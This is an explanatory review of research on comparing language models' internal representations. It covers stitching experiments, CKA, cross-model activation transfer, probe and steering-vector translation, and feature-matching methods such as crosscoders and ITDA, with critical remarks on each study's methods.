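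Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched small language models with three or four layers. Some used the common activation function GeLU, and others used SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Starting in a GeLU model and finishing in a SoLU model hurt performance less than the reverse. They suggest that GeLU models may hold more useful information. However, SoLU models also lost less performance when stitched to themselves, where a perfect map would change nothing. Part of the asymmetry may therefore arise only because SoLU models are easier to stitch into.

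Models that start from the same weights can be joined without a map between their hidden states. Brown and colleagues took copies of BERT that did equally well on a standard test of sentence logic but very differently on a test with misleading word overlap. Joining a copy that did well on the second test to one that did poorly barely reduced accuracy when the join was in the early layers, but accuracy fell sharply when the join came after 75 per cent of the layers. CKA also showed the difference in these late layers.

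A version of Pythia-2.8B also stood out under CKA, because its middle layers differed from those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters. This difference was not visible in test scores, which improve steadily with size across the Pythia models. The model itself may therefore be unusual, not just the copy that Jalouzot and colleagues excluded.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched larger models within three families using affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset). They trained the maps to reproduce the other model's hidden states and to undo each other, without using the prediction error. The table gives the error on web text as cross-entropy, where lower is better.

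| Start in | Finish in | First model alone | Second model alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160m | Pythia-70m | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

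GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium performed almost as well as GPT-2 small alone. Each of the other five combinations did worse than either of the two models it combined. An increase in loss from 2.36 to 3.28 multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. These models share much of what they represent, but an affine map does not make their layers interchangeable.

### Why a powerful map can mislead

A sufficiently powerful map could reconstruct the original text from model A's hidden states and then repeat the computation of model B's first layers. The stitch would then succeed for any model A whose hidden states preserve the text, even if they represent it very differently from model B's. A map trained on the final task could also learn to solve the task itself.

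*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that show such problems in practice. Smith and colleagues made stitches work between images and birdsong recordings, and even from random clusters that no model had produced. Balogh and Jelasity found that maps trained on the task can make distant layers look similar by giving the second model vectors unlike any it normally receives. Training a map to match hidden states directly, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this risk. Smith and colleagues also got misleading results with small maps, so limiting the map's size is not enough.

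Kotama and colleagues stitched RWKV, a recurrent model, to a Pythia transformer. Both models have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer. The researchers used one adapter, with 268.5 million parameters, for all layers. They trained it to reconstruct each model's states from a shared space and to give both models similar codes for the same token. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions where guessing would score about 25 per cent. RWKV alone scored 61.8 per cent and Pythia alone 65.3 per cent.

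| Layers run in the first model | Pythia into RWKV, adapter | Pythia into RWKV, affine map | RWKV into Pythia, adapter | RWKV into Pythia, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 41.9 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 34.8 |
| 25 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

An affine map worked nearly as well as the adapter in one direction, so the adapter's power can't explain the whole result. The second model also contributed. When Kotama and colleagues took Pythia's states after five layers and sent them straight to its output, accuracy was only 26.8 per cent.

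Even so, CKA between layers with the same number averaged just 0.05. The researchers calculated CKA from the raw hidden states, where a few large coordinates can dominate the score, whereas the adapter first rescales every coordinate to the same variance. This may be why the stitches worked despite the low CKA.

The adapter's training text also affected perplexity. The adapter was trained only on instruction data, and on Wikipedia text the combination of five Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the combination's perplexity to 21.7, so much of the increase came from the adapter rather than from a mismatch between the models.

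### A linear map that works only near the output

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) obtained a very different result for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fitted affine maps on 4,000 questions from MMLU and tested them on another 100. Because the models' tokenizers differ, the researchers paired tokens by where they end in the text.

| Depth of the hidden states | Accuracy, Qwen's states read by Llama's output head | Accuracy, Llama's states read by Qwen's output head |
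|---|---|---|
| One quarter, half and three quarters | 0 | 0 |
| Second-to-last layer | 67 | 0 |
| Last layer | 70 | 58 |

The researchers conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output stage and not evidence of shared reasoning. But unlike stitching, their test skipped the second model's remaining layers and sent the converted vectors straight to its output head, the matrix that produces token scores. The head normally receives only the final hidden state, so Llama's own layer-16 states might also produce nonsense there. Testing each model's own middle states the same way would show how much of the failure comes from the map.

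The paper also reports that the fit in the middle layers was accurate to machine precision. This probably describes how precisely the computer solved the fitting equations. The maps can't have predicted the hidden states perfectly, because about 1.55 million token pairs are far too many for a linear map to fit exactly.

The last-layer result does show that one model's output head can decode another's final state. Qwen alone scored 70 per cent and Llama alone 58, so accuracy depended on which model had processed the question. By the last layer that model has already computed its answer, and the map only has to translate it. This fits the paper's finding that, across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of generated text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically.

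### Putting one model's state into another

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested the middle of the network with the remaining layers in place. The study trained a small neural network to convert one model's hidden states at half depth into the other's. For three pairs of left-to-right models, the correct state for a new question was the closest of 20 candidates to the converted state 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

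The study then replaced the hidden state of one token in the prompt "Answer:" with a converted state and let the second model write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the hidden states for this text were closest to those for the original question. The control used the state for a different question.

| First model | Second model | Success with the right state | Success with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
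| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The positive result is weak evidence. Only seven of 30 trials succeeded, and because the trials used ten questions with three random seeds each, the successes could come from just three questions. Even the successful texts were only loosely related to the question. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area.

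The failures with Mistral-7B are also hard to interpret, because changing a single token might never succeed in this test. Inserting Mistral's own state for the same question would show whether it can. Stitching, by contrast, converts every token, so the second model receives much more information.

These results are compatible with Wolfram and Schein's finding that models share nearest neighbours at every depth, because a converted state can be closer to the right state than to any other and still be inaccurate. Suppose the right state is 0.6 away and every other candidate is at least 1 away. Retrieval succeeds every time, but the error of 0.6 might lie in the directions that the next layer depends on.

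The share of variance explained is a poor guide to whether another model can use the converted states. Kotama and colleagues mention a result by Zhang and Xin in which a linear map between two small Pythia models explained 88 per cent of the variance, but inserting the converted states hurt performance on tasks with several reasoning steps. The adapter for RWKV and Pythia explained only 56 to 59 per cent, yet many of its combinations answered questions well.

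### Are models more alike when they fail?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether similar hidden states accompany successful reasoning. They gave 800 problems to 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the models' hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The problems were 200 each from GSM8K (maths), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag. They repeated the main comparison with two models of about 70 billion parameters.

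The 14 models' hidden states were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.645 on the hard problems and 0.584 on the easy ones. The two large models showed a similar gap in CKA. The researchers conclude that similarity reflects how models take in a prompt rather than a shared way of reasoning.

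The gap in CKA between hard and easy problems varies by benchmark. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 on misconceptions and 0.007 on HellaSwag, but lower by 0.122 in maths. These four gaps average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are combined. The combined hard and easy sets may contain different mixtures of benchmarks, and models can easily distinguish a maths problem from a multiple-choice question, so much of the combined gap could come from differences in format.

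Ordinary CKA also rises as the number of texts falls. By Murphy and colleagues' formula for random vectors, the difference between 201 and 224 texts can change the score by at most about 0.03. But the hard and easy sets within a benchmark of 200 problems could differ much more in size. If few science problems were hard and few maths problems were easy, the bias would raise CKA for hard science and easy maths, which matches the reported pattern. Computing debiased CKA on sets of equal size would test this explanation.

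Prompt length is another possible cause. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems spread attention over more tokens, which makes models' states more alike. They support this with measurements of attention entropy. But the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so longer prompts would tend to have higher entropy even if they were no harder. Usama and Chang report no control for length. The gap appeared with all three prompt formats they tried, but they used each format for both hard and easy problems, so this doesn't rule out length as the cause.

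The study also compared layers before and after the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The researchers interpret this drop as a gap between understanding the input and generating the output, although all the states come from the prompt. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own figure of 0.917 for deep layers, and with Gabriel and colleagues' finding that agreement was highest at the final layer.

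Average CKA was higher for untrained copies of the models (0.864) than for the trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar. Cárdenas Piepereit also found higher CKA without training for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, but mutual k-NN rose from about 0.05 without training to between 0.18 and 0.30 with it. In Usama and Chang's study, nearest-neighbour overlap, like CKA, was higher without training, so the effect of training remains unclear.

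For their causal test, the researchers trained a probe to predict from one model's hidden states whether that model's answer would be correct. On other models, the probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always choosing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test on easy problems. The researchers conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

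That conclusion is too strong, because a hidden state can contain information about a problem's difficulty that doesn't help the model choose between the possible answers. Removing this information may not change the answer. The directions that best predict a property may also differ from those the model uses.

### Do probes and steering vectors carry over?

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined that difference in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to a hidden state. The usual steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state for texts with a given property minus the average for texts without it.

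A good probe gives less weight to directions in which texts vary for other reasons. If the mean difference is (1, 1) and the variances within each group are 1 and 9, the best linear probe points along (1, 0.11). It gives little weight to the second coordinate, although both coordinates normally change with the property. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering along the best probe direction with steering along the mean difference, at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment.

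Probes and steering vectors also need different translations between models. If $M_{A\to B}$ converts model A's states into model B's coordinates and $M_{B\to A}$ does the reverse, a steering vector $\delta$ and a probe $w$ become

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

The probe uses the reverse map because model B's state has to be converted into A's coordinates before A's probe can be applied to it. If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same result.

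An affine map's constant offset should not be added to a translated steering vector, because the vector is a difference between two hidden states and the offset cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless includes the offset in its formula, which shifts every translated vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and tested all six ordered pairs of models for truthfulness and sentiment, 12 cases in all. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. The translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the second model's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probes kept. Nine cases were inconclusive under the criteria the researchers had set in advance for calling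 a result shared or not shared.

Part of the difference comes from using AUC, which changes little when probes that score close to the maximum get slightly worse. On a scale without this limit, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their performance and still did better than steering in nine of the 12 cases. The maps may also explain part of the loss in steering, because they accounted for 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

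Other results vary with the concept and the map. When Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma-2 answer in another language, the transferred vectors worked almost as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that rotated steering vectors came within 5.6 points of a model's own vectors on a measure of steering success, while an unrestricted linear fit did worse. A rotation has less freedom to fit accidental patterns in the training texts.

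Adding almost any large vector changes a model's output, so these experiments need good controls. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares each translated vector with the second model's own vector, a random direction and a rotation fitted to mismatched concepts. It also tests concepts that were not used to fit the map.

### Naming the features that differ

A similarity score or a stitching penalty doesn't identify what differs between two models. Sparse autoencoders can help, because researchers can look up the texts that activate each learned feature. But the features of two separately trained autoencoders aren't automatically matched to each other.

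To move an autoencoder from a small model to a larger one, Chen and colleagues converted the larger model's states into the small model's coordinates, applied the autoencoder and converted the result back. The transferred autoencoder performed worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions. But using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy on the Pythia pair by 30 to 50 per cent.

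Researchers examined which features transferred between two GPT-2 models. To separate grammar from meaning, they rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the content. They classed features that stayed active in every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The larger model may therefore use its extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings.

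Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning one set of features from several models at once. Each feature has a separate direction in every model. When there are two models, a feature whose direction has almost zero length in one appears to belong only to the other. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) note in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* that earlier researchers used crosscoders to find features present in a fine-tuned model but not in its base model.

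The training method can create such differences artificially. Training usually penalizes a crosscoder for active features and for the length of their directions. If a feature is weak in one model, shrinking its direction there to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so a shared feature looks exclusive to the other model. A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Researchers should check whether an apparently exclusive feature helps reconstruct the other model's states.

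Ordinary autoencoders have a similar weakness, since two trained on the same model with different random seeds can learn different features. Comparing their features would show how much disagreement to expect when the model is the same. McCann's experiment with random noise showed that accurate reconstruction isn't enough evidence either.

ITDA uses actual hidden states as features. It goes through a set of texts and approximates each token's hidden state using a few states already in its dictionary. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new state to the dictionary and labels it with the text and token it came from. These labels can be compared across two models, even though the states themselves can't be compared directly. The similarity score is the number of labels that appear in both models' dictionaries divided by the number that appear in at least one.

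Leask and colleagues report that building a dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time it takes to train an autoencoder, which let them apply the method to Llama-3.1 70B and 405B. The score was also better than CKA and SVCCA at matching corresponding layers. For the Pythia models, predictions made from the rebuilt states were about as good as those made with autoencoders, or slightly worse, but for Gemma-2 they were considerably worse.

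The score depends on the settings as well as the models. If one dictionary has 1,000 entries and the other has 2,000, the score can't exceed 0.5 even if the larger one contains every entry in the smaller. The error threshold determines each dictionary's size, and since the scale of hidden states is arbitrary, the same threshold can be strict for one model and loose for another. The order of the texts also matters, because a state enters the dictionary only if earlier entries can't rebuild it.

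A label also identifies a token but not what was unusual about its hidden state. If the word "bank" in a sentence about rivers appears in only one dictionary, the models may differ in how they represent rivers, word senses or the word's position in the sentence. Changing these one at a time in new sentences would help identify the cause.
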